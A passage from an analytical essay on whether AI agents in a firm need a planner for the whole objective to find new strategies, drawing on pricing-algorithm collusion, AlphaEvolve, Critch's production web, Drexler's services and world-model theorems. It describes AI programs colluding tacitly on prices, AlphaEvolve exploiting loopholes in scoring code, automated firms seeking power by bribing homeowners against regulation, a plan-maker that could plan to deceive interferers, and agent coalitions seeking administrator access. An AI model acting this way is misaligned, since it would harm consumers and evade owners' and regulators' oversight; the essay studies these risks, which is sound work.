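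In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing programs competing in simulated markets would learn to keep prices high together. Two sellers gain if both charge a high price, but each can temporarily gain more by undercutting the other. Sellers who agree to keep prices high break competition law in most countries. The programs could not make such an agreement because they had no means of communicating.

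They used Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every situation s and every price a it might charge. The situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged in recent periods. The entry estimates how much profit the program will earn from now on if it charges that price. After each period the program observes its profit π and the new situation s′, and updates the one entry it has just used:

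new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × (highest Q in s′)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest result gets. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, sets how much future profit counts compared with profit today. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks a price at random to keep learning.

Nobody stored a collusive strategy in the table in advance, and even a small table allows an enormous number of strategies. With two sellers, ten possible prices and a memory of one period, there are 100 situations and 1,000 entries. A strategy names one price for each situation, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ strategies.

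Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. They sustained these prices through punishment. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The punishment made undercutting unprofitable, so each program was doing well given what the other did. High prices alone might only have meant that the programs had failed to learn. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial, and it survived differences in cost and demand.

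This experiment is the section's most direct evidence about strategies that span several units. Neither program had a model of the other or of the customers, and nothing in the simulation represented the two sellers' joint profit. Each program's reward was its own seller's profit, and because it learned from the discounted sum of those profits, forgoing a quick gain from undercutting could raise its total. Of the three abilities in Carlsmith's account, the programs had a goal and a way to compare options, but no causal model. If the battery maker's procurement and production agents learned in this way from the firm's profit, they might arrive at a joint policy that neither could describe. The experiment does not show that they would do so if each learned only from its own target.

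The programs also took on the order of hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, though prices began to rise much earlier. 300,000 periods would last about seven months at one price change a minute, and more than 800 years at one a day. Calvano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn slowly by design and say that the time scale remains an open issue. A real seller would also lose money on each bad price, whereas mistakes in a simulation are free.

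### Search that starts with knowledge

Language models can make such a search much shorter, because they rarely propose anything completely senseless. In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and code that scores any candidate. Language models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes, the scoring code runs the new versions, and the system stores the good ones for later rounds. It repeats this many times, with no component planning a route to the final program.

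AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. For complex numbers, the best known method of its kind had needed 49 since 1969. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that, according to Google, recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. The results were worse when the developers switched off the evolutionary part and kept asking the models to improve the same starting program, which suggests that selection contributed something the models could not supply alone. ShinkaEvolve, a later system from the company Sakana AI, needed only about 150 candidates to set a record for packing 26 circles into a square.

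None of these candidates is blind in Campbell's sense. The models were trained on a vast amount of text about algorithms, and their instructions describe the problem, so they represent the goal and something about what might achieve it. AlphaEvolve is therefore poor evidence that a system can find new solutions without representing the goal, but it is better evidence about how much planning the task needs. The models only have to suggest changes that are sometimes good, because the scoring code discards the rest. A specialist agent in a firm could similarly suggest a dozen changes to a contract, and the firm could check its accounts to see which one made money.

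The outcome then depends on the score. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025, they found it very good at exploiting loopholes in their scoring code, such as overly loose tolerances for approximate answers. The programs that survived this way scored well but were useless to the mathematicians. Selection can therefore produce something that looks like deception without any intention to deceive, as it did with digital organisms that evolved to hide how fast they could copy themselves. AlphaEvolve also needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly and with little computing power, which is available for a matrix algorithm but not for the purchase of a refinery.

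### Competition between firms as the evaluator

In an economy, the market can do the scoring without a programmer having to write down the criteria. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines where this might lead if AI systems run most companies. In his first story, software firms sell assistants that recommend more profitable decisions to managers. The assistants soon replace the managers, and companies that don't adopt them fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Regulators lose track of the web, and its goods are so cheap that they find it hard to object. The web eventually uses up resources that people need to survive.

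Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, AI systems replace engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves instead of losing their customers to digital currencies. The outcome is the same, because competition rewards faster production regardless of who supplies it. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends to run its course regardless of which agents carry out which steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is at the front. He describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the world producing faster, and he warns against treating the process as an agent.

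In a further version of the story, automated trading organizations adopt power-seeking strategies. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, set up anonymous news sites that leak true information about other companies, and copy each other's successes. One buys controlling shares in property companies, and many homeowners receive cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. No part of this web of organizations plans for the whole. But Critch writes that most of the organizations realize that better bargaining would earn them more and then buy what they need, so each plans for its own earnings. The story therefore illustrates how an economy could gain power without a planner for the whole, although each firm in it may have its own planner.

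Paul Christiano, who had debated a similar question about groups with Yudkowsky, raised a different objection to the story. He asked why a company would aim to maximize production if its AI systems served its shareholders. A company that served its shareholders would also have to automate, trade and invest to compete, but it could still give them the proceeds. Competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not why they would stop benefiting their owners, or why an automated chief executive who could see disaster coming would not tell the board. Christiano thought that either the individual systems must be misaligned after all, or the companies together must form some new kind of agent that the story doesn't describe.

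Critch replied that the boards would cause the problem themselves. Meetings between the board and the automated chief executive take time, so a board that fears falling behind would tell the system to act without meetings. Every board might wish the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal. Christiano thought that firms would have to give up very little efficiency to keep serving people. Critch agreed about the long run but expected the lost efficiency to matter early on, when firms that aimed only to grow could pull ahead.

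They disagree about whose interests the firms end up serving, but they are much closer on what firms would do to compete. Christiano accepted that in the limit one could predict maximally efficient investment by all the machines. This supports Alchian's point that someone can predict behaviour from what survives, without knowing the motives. However, the prediction assumes strict competition. A reader who admired Critch's post pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation.

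Even strict competition can be slow. Suppose firms with refineries produce 1 per cent of an industry's output and grow 5 per cent faster each year than the others. The ratio of their output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 a year, so they need about 94 years to reach half the industry (1.05⁹⁴ ≈ 98). If they grew 50 per cent faster, they would need about 11 years. Firms run by software could shorten this a great deal, because an owner can copy a successful firm's instructions in minutes, although the refinery would be harder to copy.

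### An evaluator can carry the objective

A defender of the planner can fairly reply that, in every example, something measured success at the whole task. Derex and colleagues timed the wheel, and Lehman and Stanley's program checked for the exit. The pricing programs received their sellers' profits, AlphaEvolve had its scoring code, and competition between firms rewards the ones that earn enough to survive. Selection kept the objective in the system but moved it from a planner to an evaluator.

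This reply gives up the strict claim that one component must combine the goal, the causal knowledge and the comparison of plans. A timer contains no information about why a wheel is fast and cannot generate an arrangement. The battery maker's accounts could fill the same role if something used them to decide which operating rules to keep. An auditor who searched such a firm for a planner would find none and might wrongly conclude that the firm could produce only routine moves.

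But the examples do not show that dividing the work is enough by itself. If the fifty plants kept whatever rules raised uptime, they would become very good at staying open, but they would discard a rule that doubled profit while lowering uptime. Selection finds strategies that improve whatever the evaluator measures. If a firm scores every agent on its own target and nothing on profit, only the market selects for profit. Market selection acts on the firm as a whole and involves a lot of luck, and a single firm can go bankrupt only once. It is a separate question whether local scores can lead to a strategy through steps that are each beneficial on their own.

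Search also becomes more like planning when few trials are possible. A pricing program can make hundreds of thousands of attempts in a simulation, and AlphaEvolve can test thousands of programs, but the battery maker can afford perhaps one refinery. To search among possible refineries, it would have to score them by forecast profit. Scoring options this way is planning in the looser sense that Carlsmith's four-part system illustrates, and it is also what Campbell thought people do when they seem to have foresight.

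Delayed payoffs cause the same problem even when trials are easy to run. A search that scored the firm on each quarter's profit would reject the refinery every time the idea came up. To keep the refinery until year four, the firm would have to either postpone the evaluation until then or score the purchase on a forecast of its earnings.

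## The case that planners with narrow goals are enough

A planner that forecasts only late deliveries can still find a reason to buy a refinery. Suppose the battery maker's procurement agent has to keep lithium arriving on time for the next ten years, and 30% of deliveries now arrive late. The agent traces the delays to an overloaded refinery that all three of its suppliers use. Adding a fourth supplier that uses the same refinery would not help, and larger stocks would help only until a delay outlasted them. The agent estimates that if the firm owned the refinery and put its own orders first, only 5% of deliveries would be late. No other option would reduce late deliveries nearly as much, so the agent proposes the purchase. It never considers profit, and it could reason the same way without knowing that the firm makes batteries.

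On this view, a new strategy requires planning, but the planner can have a narrow goal. An agent pursuing a subgoal still has the usual reasons to want money, influence and control over its surroundings. Tarsney's theorem about power can apply to a unit inside the firm that has a single utility function, even if that function counts only punctual deliveries. Neither of Carlsmith's two conditions, planning and an accurate picture of what power would bring, specifies how broad the goal must be. Companies run by people make similar purchases, which resource dependence theory explains by their need to control outside supplies.

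A local planner also avoids the main weakness of trial and error, because it can assess the refinery before anyone pays for it. The planner still needs a target that covers enough years, and either a very large budget or cooperation from finance.

### Knowledge that a central planner lacks

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to expect local planners to notice opportunities that a central planner would miss. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that both sides of the debate over economic planning accepted that someone should plan, but disagreed about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should make their own plans. He thought that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. Somebody on the spot knows about these, but a central office would see them only in statistics,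 which lump together things that differ in location and quality.

People on the spot still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive. Manufacturers use less of it and buy more of its substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and other people start looking for new sources. Hardly any of them need to know that a mine has closed. Hayek added that even a single mind with all the facts would need such numbers to avoid reworking its whole plan after every small change. It would give each scarce resource an index of how much that resource mattered to the plan. Someone who knew only the index could make choices that suited the whole plan.

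Using less of a metal that has become expensive is routine, so the tin example is little evidence about creative strategies. A more relevant source is Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), which describes competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Hayek says competition matters only because its results are unpredictable and mostly differ from what anyone could have deliberately aimed for. He admits that nobody can check this directly in the interesting cases, where the facts are not known in advance, because nobody can tell how many of them competition has missed. He relies instead on the history of societies that used competition, which he thinks did better.

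In the same lecture, Hayek contrasts markets with organizations, where he says only the managers' knowledge has any effect and every member must serve the same ranking of ends. This makes his argument hard to apply to a firm. Because a market has no objective of its own, it is good evidence that local planners can adjust to each other without sharing a goal, but it doesn't show that their plans will add up to more power for an organization they all belong to. Research on how companies arrive at their strategies is more useful for that question, and it suggests that Hayek underestimated how much managers leave to other people.

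### Strategies that nobody chose

Mintzberg (1979) defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". A strategy is deliberate if people intended the pattern beforehand, and emergent if the pattern appears without such an intention or despite one. He thought almost all strategies were at least partly emergent. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) places several types of strategy on a continuum between the two. In a "process" strategy, for example, leaders control how the organization makes decisions and leave the content to others.

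Most large companies fall between the two ends. Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies* describes a typical arrangement in which headquarters sets performance targets and budgets for large investments, while each business's managers have considerable freedom to adapt and experiment. The battery maker has much the same structure, with agents in place of the managers.

However, Mintzberg's definition is too broad to settle anything about creative strategies. The battery maker's second coating machine, cash reserve and second graphite supplier are all routine moves, yet together they form an emergent strategy of growing resilience. Mintzberg also argued that formal planning cannot create strategy. *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II* calls for line managers to take charge of strategy, but says that strategies come from synthesis, which formal analysis does not provide.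 This is a good argument against relying on a planning department, but a weaker one for relying on specialists, because somebody who sees only one part of the business may have too little to synthesize.

### How Intel left the memory business

The best-known case of people below top management changing a company's strategy is Intel's exit from memory chips in the mid-1980s. Stanford professor Robert Burgelman studied it in detail. Intel's founders started the company in 1968 to make memory chips, and it became the first to succeed with *DRAM*, the memory that holds the data a computer is working on.

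Intel's other main product, the microprocessor, began with an order from a Japanese calculator company. The job seemed to need about a dozen chips, but the engineer Ted Hoff reduced the number to four. One of these was a processor that could run different programs, and he later realized it had many other uses. Hoff had a narrow task, and his solution eventually became Intel's main business.

Memory chips and processors competed for space in Intel's factories, which make chips in batches on thin discs of silicon called wafers. When capacity was short, Intel gave priority to the product with the highest margin per wafer, meaning the revenue from the chips on a wafer minus the cost of making them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wafer holds 200 chips of either kind and costs $600 to process. If memory chips sell for $6 and processors for $5, a wafer of memory has a margin of $600 and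 a wafer of processors $400, so memory goes first. If the price of memory then falls to $4, its margin drops to $200 and processors go first. The production planners can make this switch without any view about the future of computing.

Prices did fall, because Japanese manufacturers turned memory into a commodity. Rumelt writes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that the Japanese factories were more automated and produced fewer defective chips per wafer, so each chip cost less to make. Intel's planners moved more and more capacity to other products. By about 1982, the company earned more from microprocessors and other logic chips than from memory.

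Intel also employed people to plan for the whole company, but they had little to do with the shift to microprocessors. Fleschner (2010), in *Paranoia Principle*, quotes Andy Grove, then Intel's president, as saying that these planners' strategies "had no bearing on anything we actually did." The production planners were already shifting capacity to microprocessors while the company-wide planners wrote reports.

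The margin rule applied to the factories but not to research, so some of Intel's best developers kept working on memory. According to *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005), top management still had to decide at the end of 1984 whether to leave the memory business. Rickard's *Only the Paranoid Survive* reproduces Grove's account of how they finally decided. Grove asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore immediately answered that the new chief executive would get out of memory, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. By 1986, Intel had lost more than $200 million, closed half a dozen factories and cut 7,000 jobs.

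The Intel episode fits a warning from Christensen and Donovan (2008) that what a company actually does can move away from its intended strategy if the criteria for everyday spending are not carefully tied to that strategy. The shift was fortunate for Intel, where production planners with a narrow job changed the company's main business several years before its leaders agreed to it.

But the planners could not complete the exit from memory themselves. Only top management could reassign the researchers and close the business, and Grove told Fleschner that the executives were "at each other's throats" over it. A later decision did more to give Intel power over its customers. Intel had been licensing its processors to other manufacturers, and Grove stopped this with the 386, which left computer makers with no other source for the chip. The margin rule could not have produced that decision, because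 it only determined how the planners divided up the wafers. Intel's most valuable strategic move of the period therefore came from someone thinking about the whole company.

Intel may also have been lucky. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, which turns Burgelman's account into a computer simulation, cites his own remark to that effect. Intel could convert its memory plants to other chips fairly easily, so each step was small and reversible, but a battery maker can't buy a refinery in such small steps.

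### Had the rule's designers already put in the objective?

A defender of the whole-objective planner could say that the rule worked because profit was already in it. The arithmetic supports this. If a factory can process W wafers, product i earns a margin of mᵢ per wafer and receives wᵢ wafers, and fixed costs are F, then

profit = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … − F, where w₁ + w₂ + … ≤ W.

As long as margins don't change with volume, a company maximizes profit by giving the product with the highest margin per wafer enough wafers to meet demand, then the product with the next highest, and so on until the factory is full. In the short run, a planner who follows this rule makes the same choices as someone maximizing the whole company's profit. Margin per wafer is very close to Hayek's index, a single number that sums up how much a scarce resource matters to the larger plan. Burgelman similarly argued that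 financial criteria can shift a company's spending away from its stated strategy and into line with market pressure.

The designers had built most of the goal into the rule, but not the strategy. The rule did not mention microprocessors, and it led Intel away from the business that its leaders thought the company existed for. Nobody had to combine the goal, the causal knowledge and the comparison of plans in one place, which the strict version of the claim requires. The production planners used the rule to compare products at current prices and costs.

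The rule also left out some sources of long-run profit. Intel's memory engineers led the company's work on making circuits smaller, which helped its other products too. A planner for the whole company would have had reason to keep making some memory at a poor margin, at least for a while, but the rule did not count what the engineers learned. Financial criteria also put new businesses at a disadvantage, because a project often can't show a good return until someone has funded it. Microprocessors avoided this problem because they were already on sale when memory prices collapsed, whereas a firm has no margin to compare for a refinery it does not own.

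Intel is therefore good evidence that a unit can change a company's direction using a measure that closely follows profit. It is weaker evidence about the battery maker, because the procurement agent there is judged on prices and punctuality, which can improve while profit falls.

### Narrow goals and broad knowledge

Hayek's person on the spot knows a great deal about local circumstances and little about anything else. An agent built on a language model knows local details from its job, such as which refinery causes the delays, but it also has the broad training that Thorstad described. Dividing the work among such agents gives each one a narrower goal without reducing what it knows.

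The agent may therefore find a strategy that is new to the organization by recalling it. Manufacturers have bought refineries before, so the agent only has to notice that its problem resembles theirs and adapt their solution. Inventing a strategy would mean finding one with no close precedent in the training data. Recall and invention are difficult to tell apart from outside, because few people know what is in the data and an adapted idea may look original. To test for recall, a researcher could place agents in an imaginary industry whose rules make familiar strategies useless. If the agents kept proposing to buy suppliers even though ownership gave no control over deliveries, they would probably be recalling. If they found a strategy that worked only under the unfamiliar rules, recall would be a less likely explanation.

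If a strategy is recalled rather than invented, a defender of the claim about planners can say, as with the million-step puzzle, that people did the planning beforehand. That may be true, but it would not reassure an auditor of the battery maker, because those people are outside the company. This defense would also limit the claim to strategies with no precedent, and few of the strategies that worry people lack one.

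Broad knowledge also makes it harder to keep an agent ignorant of the whole objective. An agent that buys lithium, graphite and cell casings can guess that it works for a battery company and that the owners want profit. It may also have a reasonable idea of how a late shipment affects earnings. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that an agent has no model of the firm's objective just because that objective isn't in its instructions. The agent is a local planner because it ranks its options by deliveries, whatever else it knows.

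The agents may also work together more easily than human specialists would. If the same language model runs all five, the procurement agent won't have to explain what an acquisition involves when it asks the compliance agent about one. Whether the agents would then cooperate depends on what each stands to gain, and would have to be tested in experiments on teams of language-model agents.

### What a large group of agents can agree on

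*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* predicts what agents with different goals will cooperate on. Two agents have a reason to work together if some joint action helps both and neither could do it as easily alone. As a group grows, it can do more, but fewer subgoals will be useful to every member. The subgoals that remain must be useful for many different purposes, which is how the literature on power-seeking describes convergent goals.

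At the battery maker, a larger warehouse for lithium might help both procurement and production, but it wouldn't help testing or compliance. All five agents could benefit from more computing power or a faster way to send each other information. The argument also predicts that agents will prefer things that one agent can use without leaving less for the others, so a password that gives administrator access to the firm's computers would be more attractive than money.

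A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a specific subgoal has a 50 per cent chance of being useful to any one agent, a general one has a 95 per cent chance, and the chances are independent. With five agents, the specific subgoal is useful to all of them about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵) and the general one about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). With fifty agents, the general subgoal's chance falls to about 8 per cent and the specific one's is practically zero. A very large group may therefore have no subgoal in common. Even then, the argument implies that big coalitions will form around general subgoals if cooperation brings large enough returns.

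The prediction fits routine moves much better than creative ones. Anyone familiar with instrumental convergence would already have listed computing power, communication and access. The refinery would drop out early, because it helps procurement and production but not the other three. Larger groups should be even less likely to agree on it. An unusual strategy is more likely to come from a small coalition, although administrator access that the whole group wanted could later help one member carry out an unusual plan.

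The argument also assumes that the agents' goals do not conflict, and according to the post, it becomes much more complicated if they do. They do conflict at the battery maker, because every dollar procurement spends on a refinery comes out of the reserve that finance has to protect. One reader added that agents who disliked where the group was heading could cooperate to stop it, but thought this was less robust than the original effect. The post offers reasoning but no experiments, and it describes its idea as somewhere between an obvious version and a false one.

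### Is a broad subgoal the whole objective under another name?

The procurement agent reached the refinery because its target covered ten years, and a critic could object that such a target is hardly narrow. An agent responsible only for this month's deliveries would probably have called the suppliers. An agent that had to secure lithium for ten years at the lowest total cost would need to think about loans, new mines and export controls. If it had to secure lithium whatever happened, it would also have to keep the firm solvent, since a bankrupt firm receives no deliveries. It would then be planning for most of what the owners care about, and calling it a local planner may only hide the fact that the firm has a planner for the whole objective.

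The objection is partly right. A broader subgoal gives an agent more reasons to model the rest of the firm, and the distinction between the two kinds of planner becomes less useful as the subgoal broadens. But an agent can model profit without aiming for it. Procurement might protect the firm's solvency only because it needs somebody to pay for lithium, just as a tenant may care whether the landlord can afford to repair the roof.

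To tell whether an agent is planning for its subgoal or for the whole organization, a tester can check whether it would still choose the strategy if it helped the subgoal and hurt the organization. Suppose the agent is given two versions of the refinery purchase, both of which cut late deliveries from 30 in 100 to 5. In one, the firm's profit rises by $20 million a year, and in the other it falls by $20 million, which the firm can easily survive. An agent that buys the refinery in both cases is ranking its options by deliveries. If it buys only in the profitable case, profit is affecting its choice. The tester could then add a third version in which the purchase raises profit but makes more deliveries late. A planner for the whole firm would accept it, while a procurement planner concerned only with late deliveries would not.

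If the loss were large enough to threaten the firm's survival, a pure local planner would also decline the purchase, because it would expect deliveries to stop. The agent might also refuse because it expected finance to block the deal, so the tester would have to tell it that the money was already approved. Developers also train language models to be helpful and not just to follow instructions literally, so a procurement agent built on one might turn down the harmful purchase because it guesses that the owners would object. It would then behave like a planner for the whole objective even though nobody gave it that objective.

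By this test, Intel's production planners were planning locally, at least when they followed the rule. They would have kept moving wafers to the higher-margin product even if losing memory production had damaged the company's technology. The hypothetical procurement agent is also local if it buys the refinery in both versions. If real agents of that kind found such purchases without a precedent in their instructions, they would disprove the claim that only a whole-objective planner can find them.

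Local planners would still overlook some strategies. Suppose a campaign to relax a safety rule would cost $5 million and be worth $2 million to each of four units. The firm would gain $3 million overall, but no unit would pay for it alone. The four units could split the cost, at $1.25 million each, if one of them noticed that the others would benefit and could persuade them to contribute. Otherwise, the firm would need someone whose job was to add up the benefits.

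## The case that pressure for new strategies produces a planner

An organization that keeps missing opportunities like that campaign can get a planner by hiring a strategist, buying planning software, or training its agents together on the firm's results until one of them learns to plan for the whole firm. According to the fourth position, an organization under pressure to find new strategies will sooner or later do one of these things. If so, an auditor would have to keep checking, because a firm with no planner in January might have one by June.

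If procurement had to pay for the planner from its own budget while all five units benefited, it would have no more reason to buy one than to fund the campaign alone. The owners would have a reason, because they want profit. The purchase therefore depends on people outside the units who already care about the whole objective.

### Strategic planning as a service

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described how AI could become generally capable without any single system that pursues broad goals. Drexler pictured a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating text or designing a circuit. One service develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover nearly any task. The collection can also produce agents, but its progress does not depend on them.

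Drexler's example of engineering design shows how bounded parts can do creative work. One part turns a client's wishes into a technical specification. Another generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A shared library stores earlier results for reuse. No part has the job of improving itself or steering the wider world.

Drexler treats strategy in a similar way. He expects software to take over decisions in which speed is critical, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and people can take their time choosing a strategy even if it calls for fast responses. For example, American nuclear strategy provides for immediate retaliation, but officials have revised it over decades. Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so executives can benefit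 from its abilities and still make the choice themselves. He thinks they will want to keep that choice, because handing it over would gain them little and the software might not share their preferences.

The service could narrow down its suggestions without ranking them by a single objective. Drexler proposes Pareto criteria, which eliminate an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose the battery maker's service finds three options. Refinery A would add $20 million a year to profit, with a 10 per cent risk of a lawsuit. Refinery B would add $15 million with a 15 per cent risk, and a long supply contract would add $8 million with a 1 per cent risk. The service drops refinery B, which is worse than A on both counts, and the executives choose between the other two.

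A firm that bought this service would have most of a whole-objective planner, even though Drexler wrote the report to challenge the assumption that very capable AI must be an agent. The software would forecast each plan's effect on the whole firm, and people would make the final comparison between plans. Their role could also shrink. Drexler warns that if developers compete to increase demand for their systems' advice, they will have an incentive to make it appealing rather than good.

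### Connecting a plan-maker to an executor

Readers of the report discussed what would happen without the executives. One imagined a plan-maker that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and an executor that reads the plan and carries out the next step. Both are bounded services, and the reader at first thought the pair would have no reason to seek power. Another reader asked why not. Limiting the plan-maker's thinking time does not limit what its plan covers, so if told to cure cancer, it could spend its hour on a plan that included deceiving anyone who might interfere.

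The first reader conceded this, but thought the problem would be easier to handle than in a single agent. The steps towards power would be in the plan, where a person could find and reject them. But someone who wanted faster results could skip this review, and the pair would then act much like an agent. Drexler himself writes that a world with comprehensive services could build general agents on request, though he expects it to have strong advisory and security services by then.

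The battery maker already has agents that can carry out a plan by signing contracts, making payments and filing documents, so it would need only a planner and some way to send them the steps. An auditor looking for a single agent with a lasting goal could miss this arrangement, since the planner might run for an hour each quarter and keep nothing in memory. The plans themselves would be better evidence, provided that the firm kept them in a form people could read.

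### Does one service end up with most of the ability?

Soares doubted that dividing AI into services would keep it bounded. In a 2022 post, he predicted that either the services would "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and so be irrelevant, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to raise the whole problem of controlling advanced AI. He was answering an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. He also expected undivided systems to become dangerous before people using divided ones could do anything about it.

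The first half of this dilemma resembles Yudkowsky's doubt that agents with a day's knowledge could make a deep discovery. The second half concerns where the ability ends up, not what goal it serves. A procurement agent could be more intelligent than the rest of the firm combined and still pursue only deliveries. Soares's dilemma therefore gives about as much support to the view that local planners are enough as to the view that a planner for the whole objective will appear. He also presents it as an expectation and gives little argument for it in the post.

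In a later discussion that reused the passage, Drexler replied that he had not assumed any limit on a service's intelligence. He argued that even very intelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that developers could easily arrange. For example, developers can give systems different knowledge and roles, and have some compete to propose solutions while others, with no memory of earlier exchanges, compete to find the flaws. This reply addresses a worry about safety, but it still allows for a very capable planner among the services.

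Drexler revisited the report in 2023, after large language models had become widely used. He thought its general picture had held up, since people were using broadly capable models for focused tasks. But he had argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and a single model that could translate, write code and answer medical questions weakened that argument. He still knew of no persuasive case that unified agents were more valuable or safer, but thought people would probably develop them anyway.

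He also expected systems of services to drift towards familiar goals such as gaining resources, even if every service had limited aims. He called these tendencies tropisms, after plant movements such as growth towards light. Selection among systems would produce them without a planner, as in Critch's production web.

### Tools that compete with agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would push people out of the role Drexler gives them. He compared tool AIs, which only supply people with information, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. A tool's answer has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it, so a firm that lets its software act will work faster and at lower cost. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because thinking itself involves choosing actions. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculation to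 run next and when to stop.

Drexler's report partly answers the point about speed by noting that executives can approve flexible strategies in advance. Suppose they allow the software to bid on any refinery that it forecasts will add at least $10 million a year to profit. They would keep their formal authority, but this purchasing rule would make the software a whole-objective planner, because the software would hold the goal, forecast the effects and compare the plans.

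How often firms would need such rules depends on the decision. In share trading, a delay of a second can be expensive. Buying a refinery usually takes months, so a day spent consulting executives makes little difference. The pressure Branwen describes should therefore be weakest for some of the strategies at issue here, unless most of the negotiating and regulatory work also speeds up.

Branwen's argument is also about an agent's autonomy, not the breadth of its goal. A procurement agent that negotiates without supervision is an agent in his sense, but it can still be a local planner. And having a planner doesn't ensure that a firm will follow it, as Intel's experience with its company-wide planners shows.

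### Why broad competence requires a model of the world

Training might produce a planner without anyone deciding to buy or design one. Part of the evidence for this concerns *world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers use it for anything from learned simulators to programs that generate video. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model precisely, as an estimate of how likely each possible next state is, given the current state and the action taken.

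They proved that an agent must contain such a model if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Their proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the probabilities of each action's results never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state completely, and the goal and the history so far determine its action. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

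The proof shows how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that restarting a jammed machine works 70 per cent of the time, and a tester wants to learn this number from the production agent. The tester gives the agent a goal that it meets if it presses a green button and at most k of the next 100 restarts work, or if it presses a red button and more than k work. A perfect agent chooses the button more likely to meet the goal, so it presses red for every k up to 69 and green from 70 onwards. The tester can read 70 in 100 from the value of k at which the agent switches.

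If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent manages longer sequences or fails less often. With p at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and 0.007 if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the permitted error at 101 steps is almost 0.005, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. This exception is important for strategy, where an opportunity may come up once in many years.

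Agents that pursue only immediate results are another exception. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals for the next step even if its choices contain no information about the probabilities. They also trained agents in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model if the agents did well on average.

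Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. The extension requires δ to be below one half. It also defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof for partly hidden worlds, the best agent makes one informed choice and then moves at random until it succeeds, which works because there is no penalty for being slow. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if goals carried a time penalty. Firms routinely face such a penalty because they pay interest while they wait.

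### A model of the world without a goal

The theorem holds for any architecture, so it could in principle apply to a whole organization. If the battery maker could accept almost any multi-step goal from its owners and pursue it nearly as well as possible, a model of its surroundings could be derived from its behaviour. No single agent in the organization would need to hold the whole model.

Real firms are competent at a much narrower range of goals. The battery maker pursues one main objective, and the theorem does not apply to an agent that is good at only one goal. Even where the theorem applies, it recovers only causal knowledge. The tester supplies the goals, so the result gives no reason to think that the firm represents profit. Richens and colleagues add that they prove a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore covers the causal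 knowledge a planner needs, but not the goal or the ability to compare plans.

Causal knowledge may be the hardest part of a planner to acquire. Someone with an accurate model of the world can work out a good course of action for any well-defined objective without further trial and error. A firm that trained its agents on many long and varied tasks might therefore come close to having a planner as a side effect. Its owners could then state the goal in a sentence and buy software to compare the plans.

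### Planning that nobody programmed

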